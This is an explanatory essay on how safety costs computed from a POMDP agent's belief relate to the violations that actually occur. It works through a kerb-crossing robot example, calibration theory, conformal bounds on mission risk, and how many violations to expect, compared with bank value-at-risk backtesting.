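# Safety costs computed on an agent's belief, and the violations that actually occur

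## What does it mean for an agent to judge its safety on a belief?

An agent acting in the physical world, such as a delivery robot or an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, can seldom observe everything that affects the safety of its next move. Its sensor readings are partial and noisy, so it usually maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything it has done and observed so far. It then chooses actions by their expected results under that distribution. To account for safety, a designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and sets a limit on that cost, and the agent uses its belief to compute whether a plan's expected cost stays within the limit.

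An agent computes the safety of a plan from its belief about the world, which may differ from the world itself. A plan can therefore satisfy a safety constraint according to the belief, yet violate the constraint more often than the computation allowed when a machine carries it out. This problem arises in robotics, control engineering and artificial intelligence, and most work on it starts from the same mathematical model.

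### The model and the belief

The model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It came out of operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for researchers in artificial intelligence. Their opening example is a robot finding its way round a large office building. It sometimes overshoots a turn, a corridor sometimes looks to its sensors like a corner, and it may end up almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A POMDP describes such a situation with these parts:

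- a set of states s, the ways the world can be, exactly one of which is true at any moment and none of which the agent sees directly;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a set of observations o, with an observation model O(o | s′, a), the assumed probability of each sensor reading in each true state;
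- a reward r(s, a) for getting the job done;
- an initial belief b₀, the distribution over states before the agent has observed anything.

The constrained version, the one that matters for safety, adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a limit on the total cost the agent may accumulate.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent in two. One part, which engineers now usually call the filter, updates the belief after every action and reading. The other part, the policy, maps the current belief to an action. The filter works by Bayes' rule, in two steps. It first predicts where the action will have taken the world:

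p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

It then corrects that prediction by the reading o that arrives, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the reading in that state and rescaling so that the total is 1:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) p(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) p(x)

An example from the 1998 paper shows both steps. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there but cannot tell the other three squares apart. It starts with a third of its belief on each of those three and tries to move east. The move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it the opposite way. Prediction puts one third of the probability on the goal. If the agent then does not observe the goal, correction sets that probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so the belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. Not observing the goal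 is also an observation, but it changes the belief less than observing the goal, which would have put all the belief on the third square.

Both steps are necessary, and it is easy to leave one out. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) acknowledge in *Belief-State Engine* that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper omitted the prediction step, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change between readings. They also point out that agents built on large language models, as commonly deployed, have no filter and act on a growing text log of past actions and observations. Such an agent has no belief to compute a cost on until somebody adds one. Chattopadhayay and Halder added a separate module that runs the two equations above and passes only the resulting distribution to the language model.

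A belief computed by the exact update, with the correct T and O, contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent doesn't need to keep the history. The exact update usually can't be computed except in small problems. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) worked with a robot on a space-robotics test platform that could locate itself only by detecting its collisions with the walls. Its belief was a set of sample states called particles. The filter moved each particle forward using the motion model, then resampled the set in favour of the particles that best fitted the latest reading. Such a belief is approximate even when the model is correct.

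### Putting a limit on danger

Given a belief, the cost of an action is an average over the states the agent might be in:

c(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) c(s, a)

The belief cost of an action is its immediate cost averaged over the agent's current belief. If the designer gives a collision a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the belief cost is the probability, under that belief, that the action causes a collision. Graded costs make it harder to interpret, since a belief cost of 0.01 could mean a 1% chance of a loss of 1 or a certain loss of 0.01, such as a scratch. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, call this average the conventional definition but object that it can hide dangerous states to which the belief assigns significant probability.

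Designers turn costs into constraints in two main ways. One limits the expected total cost of a run:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here d is the budget and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks costs lying further in the future. The other way is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability that anything goes wrong at all. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, write it with a failure set F, which contains every pair of state and action that counts as a failure:

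P( (sₜ, aₜ) is in F at some time t ) ≤ Δ

They follow Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, in calling the probability on the left the execution risk of the policy. Execution risk is attractive because Δ has a practical meaning; aviation, for instance, already states its requirements as target failure probabilities. If each failure costs 1, there is no discounting and a run can fail only once, the two constraints coincide, because the expected number of failures then equals the probability of failure. Otherwise they differ. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against substituting one for the other, because a planner can meet an average budget and still permit a small set of severe violations.

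The point at which the limit applies also matters. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has an even chance of being rocky, and tunnel B is certainly smooth. Rocks do damage worth 10, and the expected total, computed at the start, must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time. If it reads "rocky", the belief in rocks rises to 80% and the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8, but the optimal policy under the constraint still sends the rover in. The constraint allows this because the sensor reads "not rocky" in the other half of runs, where the expected damage is 2, and the average of 8 and 2 is 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and propose a constraint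 that must hold at every belief the agent reaches as well as at the start. Not everyone will think the rover is misbehaving, since it does what its designer specified, but the designer specified the wrong constraint if the rover was never meant to enter when it expects damage of 8.

### Four quantities

These numbers are easy to confuse, and the literature has no settled names for them. Four of them need to be distinguished.

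The belief cost, c(b, a), is the expected cost of a single action a, given what the agent has observed so far. It changes with each new observation.

The agent or its designer computes the planned cost for a whole policy before the run begins. It is the expected total cost over all the sequences of readings and actions that could follow, each weighted by its probability in the agent's model. This is the average of Σₜ γᵗ c(bₜ, aₜ) when the model generates the readings and the filter generates the beliefs. A planner declares a policy safe if its planned cost is within the limit.

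The true expected cost is the average total cost of the same policy when it runs in the real environment. The real environment generates the readings, and the total cost, Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ), is computed from the true states, which the agent never sees. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) constrains this quantity. Its agent keeps only a fixed window of recent readings and actions, so its belief is approximate, and a policy that satisfies the constraint in the approximate model may violate it in the original problem.

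A realised violation is a single event rather than a probability. At a given moment in a run, the true state and the action together either broke the constraint or did not. One collision therefore cannot show that a planned cost of 1% was wrong, although a long enough record of collisions can.

The gap is the true expected cost minus the planned cost. A positive gap means that the agent is less safe than it computed. A negative gap means that it is safer than it computed, which usually makes a robot hesitate where it could have gone. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) attributes positive gaps to a hidden assumption in chance constraints. The planner treats the probabilities from its localisation and prediction software as calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the situations given a 1% risk end in a collision.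 When the software is overconfident, a trajectory can formally satisfy the chance constraint and still be unsafe in execution.

In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues remarked that an agent that scores its actions by their average reward over its belief appears to be rewarded "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answered that with correct models of transitions and observations, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so the average is also the true expected reward. The same holds for safety costs, and in both cases the models must be correct and the belief update exact.

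Wang and colleagues stress that a designer leaving a hazard out of the cost function c is a different failure from an agent misjudging the probability of a listed hazard. The two look similar from outside, but only the misjudged hazard can make the planned cost differ from the true cost, because a hazard missing from c adds nothing to either.

### A robot at the kerb

A small example illustrates the four quantities. A robot must cross a road. A vehicle is coming with probability 0.1, and otherwise the road is empty. The robot has a sensor that returns "clear" or "blocked". According to the observation model, it returns "clear" with probability 0.2 when a vehicle is coming and 0.9 when the road is empty. The robot's policy is to take two readings and cross if both are "clear". After any "blocked" reading, it stays where it is and the episode ends. The state doesn't change while the robot looks,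 and the two readings are independent given the state. Crossing in front of a vehicle counts as a collision and has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0.

The designer limits two risks to 1% each. The risk per crossing is the belief cost at the moment the robot sets off. The risk per episode is the planned cost of the whole policy, counting the episodes in which the robot never leaves the kerb.

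Because the state does not change between readings, the prediction step does nothing and the whole update is correction. After one "clear" reading the belief that a vehicle is there is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

and after the second it is

0.1 × 0.2² / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.9²) = 0.004 / 0.733 ≈ 0.55%

The possible courses of an episode are few enough to list in full.

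| Readings so far | Probability, with a vehicle | Probability, without | Belief in a vehicle | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.100 | 0.900 | 10% | looks |
| clear | 0.020 | 0.810 | 2.4% | looks again |
| clear, clear | 0.004 | 0.729 | 0.55% | crosses |
| clear, blocked | 0.016 | 0.081 | 16.5% | stays |
| blocked | 0.080 | 0.090 | 47.1% | stays |

In 10,000 episodes that go exactly as the model predicts, a vehicle is coming in 1,000. The sensor misses it on the first reading in 200 of those, and on both readings in 40. The road is empty in the other 9,000, and the robot gets two "clear" readings in 7,290 of them. So the robot crosses 7,330 times and meets a vehicle 40 times, which gives the 0.55% risk per crossing and the 0.4% planned collision probability per episode. Both are inside the limit, and they differ only because the robot stays at the kerb in more than a quarter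 of episodes.

The table also shows why an agent needs the whole distribution and not just its best guess. Before any reading, the most probable state is an empty road. A robot that acted on that state would cross without looking and meet a vehicle one time in ten.

Among policies that wait for a fixed number of "clear" readings in a row, two is the right number here. Crossing after one would carry a risk of 2.4% per crossing and 2% per episode, breaking both limits. Waiting for three would cut the risk per crossing to about 0.12%, but the robot would cross safely in only 66% of episodes, compared with 73% when it waits for two.

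The limit per crossing and the limit per episode also rule out different policies. Suppose the robot, after "clear" and then "blocked", takes a third reading and crosses if that one is "clear". It would then cross while believing there is a 4.2% chance that a vehicle is coming, four times the limit per crossing. Because that sequence of readings is uncommon, the planned risk per episode would rise only to 0.72%. A designer who had set only the episode limit would therefore accept the policy, which makes the same trade-off as the rover's on a smaller scale.

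All of these are planned figures, which follow from three assumed numbers (0.1, 0.2 and 0.9) and the assumption that the second reading is independent of the first. If the real sensor misses vehicles more than one time in five, the robot at the kerb still calculates 0.55% after two "clear" readings, but the number of collisions goes up.

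## When does the cost computed on the belief equal the true expected cost?

The planned cost equals the true expected cost when the agent's models are correct and its filter is exact, as Kaelbling and colleagues remarked in 1998. Writing out the short proof shows where it uses each condition.

### From one belief to a whole run

Let hₜ be the history at time t, meaning the initial belief and every action and reading up to then. Let P and E be probabilities and averages in the real environment. The proof starts from the claim that the belief is the distribution of the true state given the history:

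bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

At the start this holds if b₀ is correct. Suppose it holds at time t and the agent now takes action aₜ. Then

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

which is the filter's prediction step. This line needs the real transition probabilities in T. It also needs the choice of aₜ to carry no information about the state beyond what the history contains, since otherwise the belief on the right would be out of date as soon as the agent chose. When the next reading arrives, Bayes' rule with the correct O gives the correction step. The claim then holds at time t + 1, and so at every later time.

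Given the history, the average of the true cost is therefore an average over the belief:

E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ ] = Σₛ bₜ(s) c(s, aₜ) = c(bₜ, aₜ)

In other words, the belief cost is the conditional expectation of the true cost. Averaging both sides over all the histories that can occur removes the conditioning, and adding up the discounted costs over time gives

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(bₜ, aₜ) ]

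The sum converges if runs are finite, or if costs are bounded and γ is below 1. The left side is the true expected cost. The right side is the planned cost, because an agent with correct models assigns each history its true probability.

For the robot at the kerb, only one history leads to a cost, namely two "clear" readings followed by a crossing. That history has probability 0.733, and the belief cost at its end is 0.004 / 0.733. Their product is 0.004, the probability that a vehicle is coming and the sensor misses it twice. The filter divides by the probability of the history, so multiplying by that probability cancels the division. The same cancellation happens for every history in every such problem.

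Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, describe averaging over the belief and then over future readings as separate stages in building a constraint. They object to limiting only the final average, for much the same reason as in the example of the rover in the cave. Their objection is about which limit a designer should choose, and the equality holds either way.

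### What happens when a condition fails

Small departures from these conditions are enough to make the robot exceed its limits. In each row of the table below, the robot computes a risk of 0.55% every time it sets off, but one of its assumptions about its situation is wrong.

| What differs | Crossings in 10,000 episodes | Collisions | Actual risk per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,330 | 40 | 0.55% |
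| A vehicle is coming in 20% of episodes, not 10% | 6,560 | 80 | 1.2% |
| On an empty road, a vehicle arrives after the last reading 1% of the time | 7,330 | 113 | 1.5% |
| A software fault feeds each reading to the filter twice | 8,300 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Pedestrians block the robot's way in half the episodes with an empty road | 3,685 | 40 | 1.1% |

The effect of a wrong initial belief shrinks as readings accumulate, provided that belief gives the true state some probability. An error in the transition model affects the belief again at every step. That error matters a great deal here because the vehicle arrives after the robot has taken its last reading.

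The duplicated reading is a fault in the filter. The filter corrects the belief twice for one piece of evidence, so the robot crosses after a single "clear" as if it had received two. Filters that are approximate by design also break the equality, usually in subtler ways.

The pedestrians walk in front of the robot only when no vehicle is coming, so they prevent only safe crossings. Whether the robot moves therefore depends on something that is related to the true state but not in its history. The robot still has 40 collisions, but the belief costs at its 3,685 crossings add up to only 20. If it treated whether the path is blocked as a reading, it would learn that an unblocked path is weak evidence of a vehicle, and its belief would be right again.

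Chattopadhayay and Halder impose the stricter condition that their language-model agents' actions depend only on the belief. They need it for their theorem that such an agent is a sound policy on the belief. The two costs are still equal if the agent also reads the raw log, as long as the filter has processed everything in the log.

That leaves the observation model O, which designers usually have to estimate from limited data. An error in O is obvious when a reading arrives that has probability zero under the model, because the correction step would have to divide by zero. This cannot happen with correct models, so Chattopadhayay and Halder have their module log the event and flag it for a human operator. Most errors in O, however, produce readings that are ordinary under the model, so this check does not catch them.

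### Calibration

The equality has a consequence that an outsider can check: a belief that is the true distribution given the history is also calibrated.

On average, the robot crosses in 7,330 of 10,000 episodes and collides in 40 of them, which matches the 0.55% risk it computes each time it sets off. The frequencies also match its belief when it stays put. In about 970 episodes it observes "clear, blocked", and a vehicle is coming in 160 of them, or 16.5%. In about 1,700 its first observation is "blocked", and a vehicle is coming in 800, or 47.1%.

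The calibrated probability depends on what the agent knows. After one "clear" reading, the robot's belief that a vehicle is present is 2.4%. A second reading splits the 8,300 episodes with that first reading into 7,330 at 0.55% and 970 at 16.5%, and all three figures are calibrated. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid explains more generally that forecasts using more information vary around forecasts using less, and average out to them. He concludes that a risk is always relative to an information base, and he does not think there is an objective individual risk behind it.

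A calibrated belief can therefore be useless. A robot that never looked, always believed 10% and always crossed would hit a vehicle in 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, which is exactly the rate computed on its belief. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every other day.

Calibration inside a model is also easy to obtain. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, describes a test that draws a true value and data from a model, then infers the value using the same model. A 90% interval computed this way contains the true value 90% of the time. Running the robot in a simulator built from its own T and O is the same kind of test. It can expose a bug such as the duplicated reading, but it can't show that the real road has twice as many vehicles as the simulated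 one.

### Constraints that are not averages

The proof relies on the belief cost being linear in the belief, meaning that the cost of a half-and-half mixture of two beliefs is the average of their costs. Many safety constraints lack this property. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) proposes one such constraint. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the readings that might arrive, every belief in a sequence gives the safe states a probability of at least δ.

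The robot's limit of 1% per crossing is a threshold of this sort. The robot's beliefs always satisfy it, because the robot only crosses at 0.55%. In the true state, the risk is either 0 or 100%, and 40 of the 7,330 crossings exceed the limit. The test on the belief is therefore not the average of the test on the true states, so the equality does not apply to it. The threshold is still useful, because if the belief is calibrated and every crossing has a belief cost of at most 1%, then on average at most 1% of crossings end in a collision.

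Averaging other risk measures over beliefs can be misleading. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases, here the worst tenth. Suppose a collision costs 1, and the agent is equally likely to reach a belief with no risk of collision and a belief with a 20% risk. The CVaR is 0 at the safe belief and 1 at the risky one, where collisions fill the whole worst tenth, so the average is 0.5. Across both beliefs, however, the overall risk is 10%, so collisions again fill the worst tenth and the CVaR is 1. Even with a perfect filter, a planner that averaged CVaR over its beliefs would compute half the CVaR of the run as a whole.

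If a run can fail several times, the designer can handle a chance constraint by adding to the state a marker for whether a failure has already happened and assigning a cost of 1 only to the first failure. The expected total cost is then the probability of failure, and the proof holds for the enlarged state.

### Whose probabilities are these?

In the proof, P is the distribution that actually produces the states and readings. Instead of P, the agent has b₀, T and O, which together define their own distribution. An exact filter satisfies all the conditions with respect to that distribution, so an agent that reasons consistently will always conclude that its planned cost is correct.

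Decades earlier, Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) showed how uncomfortable this conclusion is. In the paper, a forecaster announces each day the probability of rain for the next day, knowing whether it rained on the days before. The forecaster is coherent, which means that no combination of bets at the announced odds is certain to lose money, and that the forecasts follow from a single probability distribution Π over everything that might happen.

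Suppose we test the forecaster on any infinite set of days, deciding whether to include each day using only information available the day before. Dawid proved that, with probability one under Π, the gap between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast over the days tested so far shrinks to zero. The restriction on choosing days plays the same role as the condition on actions that the pedestrians broke. Without it, a critic could choose only the dry days and make almost any forecaster look miscalibrated.

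For each chosen day, the proof takes the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast and divides it by the number of days chosen so far. Under Π, each of these terms has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before, for the same reason that the belief cost is the conditional expectation of the true cost. Their running total is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. Its variance is at most a quarter of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 0.41, and a martingale with bounded variance converges. By a standard lemma, the average difference between outcome and forecast over the chosen days then goes to zero.

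The forecaster's daily feedback matters here. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the known theorems and found that a coherent assessor who learns every outcome always expects to be calibrated, while one who doesn't learn them all expects it only under a further condition. Suppose a robot thinks its street is equally likely to have a vehicle 20% of the time or never. Without feedback, it will announce a 10% chance of a vehicle in every episode, even though it knows the long-run frequency will be either 0 or 20%. Its expected cost is still correct as an average over the two possible streets, but it will only ever work on one of them.

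Dawid saw his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster states the median of their belief Π about tomorrow's maximum temperature, and over many days 80% of the maxima exceed the forecast. Under Π, whether each maximum exceeds its forecast is like an independent toss of a fair coin, so this record gives the forecaster no reason to change the next forecast. Real forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated and know it, yet coherence requires them to give miscalibration probability zero. This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to something that might happen. Dawid advised treating Π as provisional, and correcting or replacing it when something happens that it gave almost no probability. He admitted that this is itself incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts.

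In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed the conclusion Dawid drew from it. He argued that coherence is a weak requirement, since even someone certain of rain on every odd-numbered day would satisfy it. He added that a complete Π already specifies how to respond to any data, so it is unclear what should prompt a change to Π, and that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit. The last point is correct, but it would give little reassurance to a designer whose fleet of robots has a record of collisions.

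Dawid thought the dilemma harmless for machines. People apply a statistical system for medical diagnosis only tentatively, and they modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the record. The same is true of the robot's filter. If the robot hit 150 vehicles in 7,330 crossings, the filter would still compute 0.55%, but its designer would not have to accept that figure.

Dawid had left open the possibility, which he thought doubtful, of a distribution that monitored its own record and could not be miscalibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out. For any forecaster, suppose it rains with probability f(x) whenever the forecast is x, where f(x) never equals x. For example, f could add 0.5 to forecasts up to 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from higher ones, so that it rains on 80% of the days when the forecaster announces 30%. The forecaster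 remains coherent and certain of being calibrated, but is miscalibrated at every forecast value that keeps coming up.

Dawid agreed with Oakes in a published reply, "The impossibility of inductive inference", and *On Individual Risk* repeats the conclusion that no forecasting system can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, credits Oakes and Dawid jointly with the simplest counterexample, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half.

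Dawid also proved a positive result. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) shows that if two sequences of forecasts use the same information and both pass the calibration tests, they must agree in the limit. Calibrated forecasts are therefore essentially unique where they exist, though nobody has a general method of finding them. Another statistician, Mark Schervish, had shown that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences of weather. Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable forecaster fails must still be sparse, since any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns them a total probability of zero.

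Belot, a philosopher, objects that the sequences on which a forecaster stays miscalibrated are not rare by another standard. He imagines two players who take turns writing out stretches of weather. One makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half, until the average error is at least 0.25 in size on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones. This player can do the same again after any move by the other, so the forecaster's record never settles. Such sequences are typical in the topological sense. Neither argument helps a designer much with a particular road, because Dawid measures rarity with the forecaster's own probabilities, which are in dispute, and Belot's "typical" doesn't measure how often the world produces such a sequence.

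Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who rounds each forecast at random can be almost sure of calibration against any sequence of outcomes. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) starts from this result. Belot notes that randomising does not help against an opponent who sees each day's announced forecast before choosing the outcome. The method also requires the forecaster to learn the outcomes, and a robot that stays at the kerb may never find out whether a vehicle was coming.

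A robot can have more collisions than its model predicts even when nature doesn't respond to its beliefs. If a road has 20% vehicles and the model assumes 10%, the robot will have twice the predicted collisions. Dawid gave a partial answer to how close the model has to be to the truth. If a forecaster gives some weight to every model in a family and learns from the data, its forecasts will become calibrated, provided the data can identify the true process. That process has to belong to the family. Dawid's example of what happens otherwise is a forecaster who treats days as independent and estimates the rate of rain. If wet days actually tend to follow wet days, the forecasts look calibrated overall, and the error shows only when somebody examines the days after rain.

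An agent can likewise treat the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state. A robot unsure of its sensor's miss rate can hold a joint belief over vehicles and miss rates. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that the filter remains well defined but requires much more computation. They add that when the agent learns its whole model from data, any claim about the true environment is only as strong as the learned model is accurate, and that "when the model is outright misspecified, none of the guarantees survive." The proof that planned cost equals true expected cost therefore assumes that the model is correct, and the agent's own calculation cannot supply evidence for that assumption.

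## How many violations should occur when the belief is right?

Evidence about an agent's model has to come from outcomes, so an evaluator needs to know how many violations to expect when the model is correct. There will usually be some, since the robot at the kerb hits 40 vehicles in 10,000 episodes even when all its assumptions are true. A robot that always crossed at a belief cost of exactly 1%, the most its limit allows, would hit about 100 vehicles in 10,000 crossings.

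### Before, during and after the run

A designer can apply a safety limit at three moments, and the kerb robot's risk is a different number at each.

Ex ante, before the run, the risk is the planned cost, 0.4% per episode.

During an episode, the chance that it will end in a collision depends on the readings so far. After one "clear" reading the chance is 0.48%, because the belief in a vehicle is 2.4% and the sensor would have to miss that vehicle again, which it does one time in five. After two "clear" readings it is 0.55%. After any "blocked" reading it is zero, because the robot stays where it is.

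Ex post, after the run, only realised violations count, so each of the 40 episodes with a collision fails.

A limit on the average cost from the start can allow a high risk after a rare observation, as when the robot reads "clear", "blocked", "clear" and crosses at a 4.2% risk. Ho and colleagues prevent this by requiring that, after every possible history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come fit the original budget. Because these are expected costs, a run can meet the requirement at every step and still end in damage. Ho and colleagues also considered the ex post alternative, a constraint that no run may ever break, and judged it likely to be too conservative for an agent that is unsure of its state. For the kerb robot, each "clear" reading divides the odds of a vehicle by 4.5 but never brings them to zero, so the only policy with no collisions is never to cross.

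A correct belief of 0.55% that a vehicle is there implies a collision about once in 183 crossings. A fleet that runs 250 episodes a day would have at least one collision on 63% of days, even if nothing were wrong with any of its robots. After a collision, investigators know that a vehicle was there, and they may wrongly conclude that the 0.55% belief was a mistake.

The collision is still evidence of the software fault that feeds each reading to the filter twice. That fault raises the risk per episode from 0.4% to 2%, which makes a collision five times as likely. An engineer who gave the fault a 1% chance beforehand should now give it just under 5%. A second collision in the next episode would raise that to 20%.

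### How limits per step add up

Expected costs add, so a delivery robot that crosses 100 roads with a 0.55% risk of collision each time has an expected total of 0.55 collisions. The probability of at least one collision is at most the sum of the separate risks, even if the crossings are not independent. If they are independent, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0055)¹⁰⁰, or 42%, which few people who approved a 1% limit per crossing would have expected.

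Vahs and colleagues wanted to limit the risk over a whole mission, and their method shows how quickly per-step limits use up the allowed risk. For each interval between two measurements, their controller records how close each particle in the robot's belief comes to the unsafe region. It ranks the particles by this distance, then changes the robot's commands as little as it can while keeping about 1 − d of the particles safe for the whole interval.

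They use conformal prediction to turn this into a statement about the true state. Conformal prediction sets an error margin from a sample of past or simulated errors, and the margin holds with a chosen frequency if the new case comes from the same source as the sample. Here the sample is the particles and the new case is the real robot. If the particles are independent draws from the true belief, and the controller can always find a command that satisfies its constraints, the robot stays safe through the interval with probability at least 1 − d. Over M measurements the guarantee becomes

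P(safe throughout) ≥ (1 − d)ᴹ

With d = 0.01 and M = 100, this guarantees only 37%.

To guarantee a 99% chance of safety over the same 100 measurements, d must be 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.0001. A d this small also requires more particles. The conformal method needs at least (1 − d)/d samples, which is 9,950 here, and the robot on the paper's hardware platform had 8,000. The paper's printed formula for d has the permitted risk where the required probability of safety belongs, so following it literally would set d at 4.5% and guarantee a 1% chance of a safe mission.

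The bound can be very loose. In one simulated environment, Vahs and colleagues had to set d at 0.1 because with a stricter limit the robot would not move from its starting belief. For a run with 50 measurements, the maximum there, the bound guarantees only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding the unsafe region. The robot avoided it in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the controller's settings. The bound counts the full d for every interval, including those the robot spends far from danger.

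The guarantee also assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues describe how particle resampling can break this assumption. If a few particles lie in the unsafe region and a new reading fits them much better than the rest, resampling copies them many times, and most of the probability moves into the unsafe region. They report that they never observed this in simulation or on hardware. But under their definition of a safe belief, a much smaller shift also breaks the assumption. With 8,000 particles and d = 0.01, at least 7,921 must be safe, so a reading that leaves 80 unsafe particles is enough. The guarantee then doesn't cover the next interval, because it requires a safe belief at the start.

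Even with an exact filter, a new reading can push the risk over the limit. At the kerb, a "blocked" reading after a "clear" one raises the believed probability of a vehicle from 2.4% to 16.5%. If the belief is correct, the updated risk averaged over the possible readings equals the current risk. So if the risk is exactly at the limit and the reading carries any information about the danger, some readings must push it over. The assumption that the risk stays within the limit is plausible only for a controller that keeps well inside it. If the risk is 0.1%, a reading can raise it to 1% or more at most one time in ten.

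### Counting collisions

If an evaluator can find out what happened, from a simulator or a roadside camera, the simplest test is to count the violations and compare their frequency with the claimed rate.

If the true risk is 1% per run and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly x violations in 1,000 runs is

P(x) = C(1000, x) × 0.01ˣ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ˣ

where C(1000, x) is the number of ways to choose which x runs fail. The expected count is 10, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Thirteen or more violations occur 21% of the time, 16 or more occur 4.8% of the time, and 20 or more occur 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who accepts a false alarm in one test out of twenty should therefore reject the claim at 16.

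That test would catch a robot whose true risk was 2% about 85% of the time, and one whose true risk was 1.5% a little over 40% of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. A robot with a true risk of 1% has 14 or more violations 13% of the time, and a robot with a true risk of 2% has 14 or fewer 10% of the time, so 14 violations would not be unusual for either.

To support a 1% limit on the risk of a violation per run, the evaluator has to show that a robot with a risk of 1% or more would probably have had more violations than the one tested. A robot with a risk of exactly 1% completes n runs without a violation with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 runs without a violation support the 1% limit at 95% confidence. If one violation occurs, the evaluator needs 473 runs. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 runs without a violation.

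The evaluator must fix the number of runs in advance, because even an unsafe robot will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row if testing continues until it does.

The clean-record test can also fail a robot that is well inside its limit. The kerb robot, whose true risk is 0.4% per episode, has only a 30% chance of completing 299 episodes without a collision, so it would fail the test 70% of the time.

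On the road where 20% of episodes have a vehicle and the robot assumes 10%, the true risk per episode is 0.8%, so the robot keeps its 1% limit and should pass a test against it. To find the gap between planned and true risk, the evaluator has to test against the planned 0.4%. At that risk, the probability of 9 or more collisions in 1,000 episodes is about 2%. At the true risk, the robot reaches 9 only about 40% of the time, so the evaluator will miss the doubling of the risk more often than not.

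### How bank supervisors count

Banks have dealt with the same problem for longer. Each day, a large bank's risk model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, called its value at risk. Supervisors compare these forecasts with the actual losses. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out the scheme for the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision. The present rule, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, took effect in the Basel standards on 1 January 2023. It counts the exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast, over the latest 250 trading days. The count puts the bank in one of three zones, and the zone sets a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement. The last three columns show how often a model lands in each zone, given its true rate of exceptions. They follow from the binomial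 table in the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The committee uses three zones because, it explains, no single threshold works. A cutoff of 5 exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models. A cutoff of 7 would reject only 1.4% of them, but it would pass 37.5% of models whose true exception rate is three times the intended rate. In the amber zone, the supervisor raises the capital requirement and the bank can offer an explanation. In the red zone, the increase is automatic and the supervisor may forbid the model. Even a year without exceptions is weak evidence, since an accurate 1% model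 has none in 8.1% of years.

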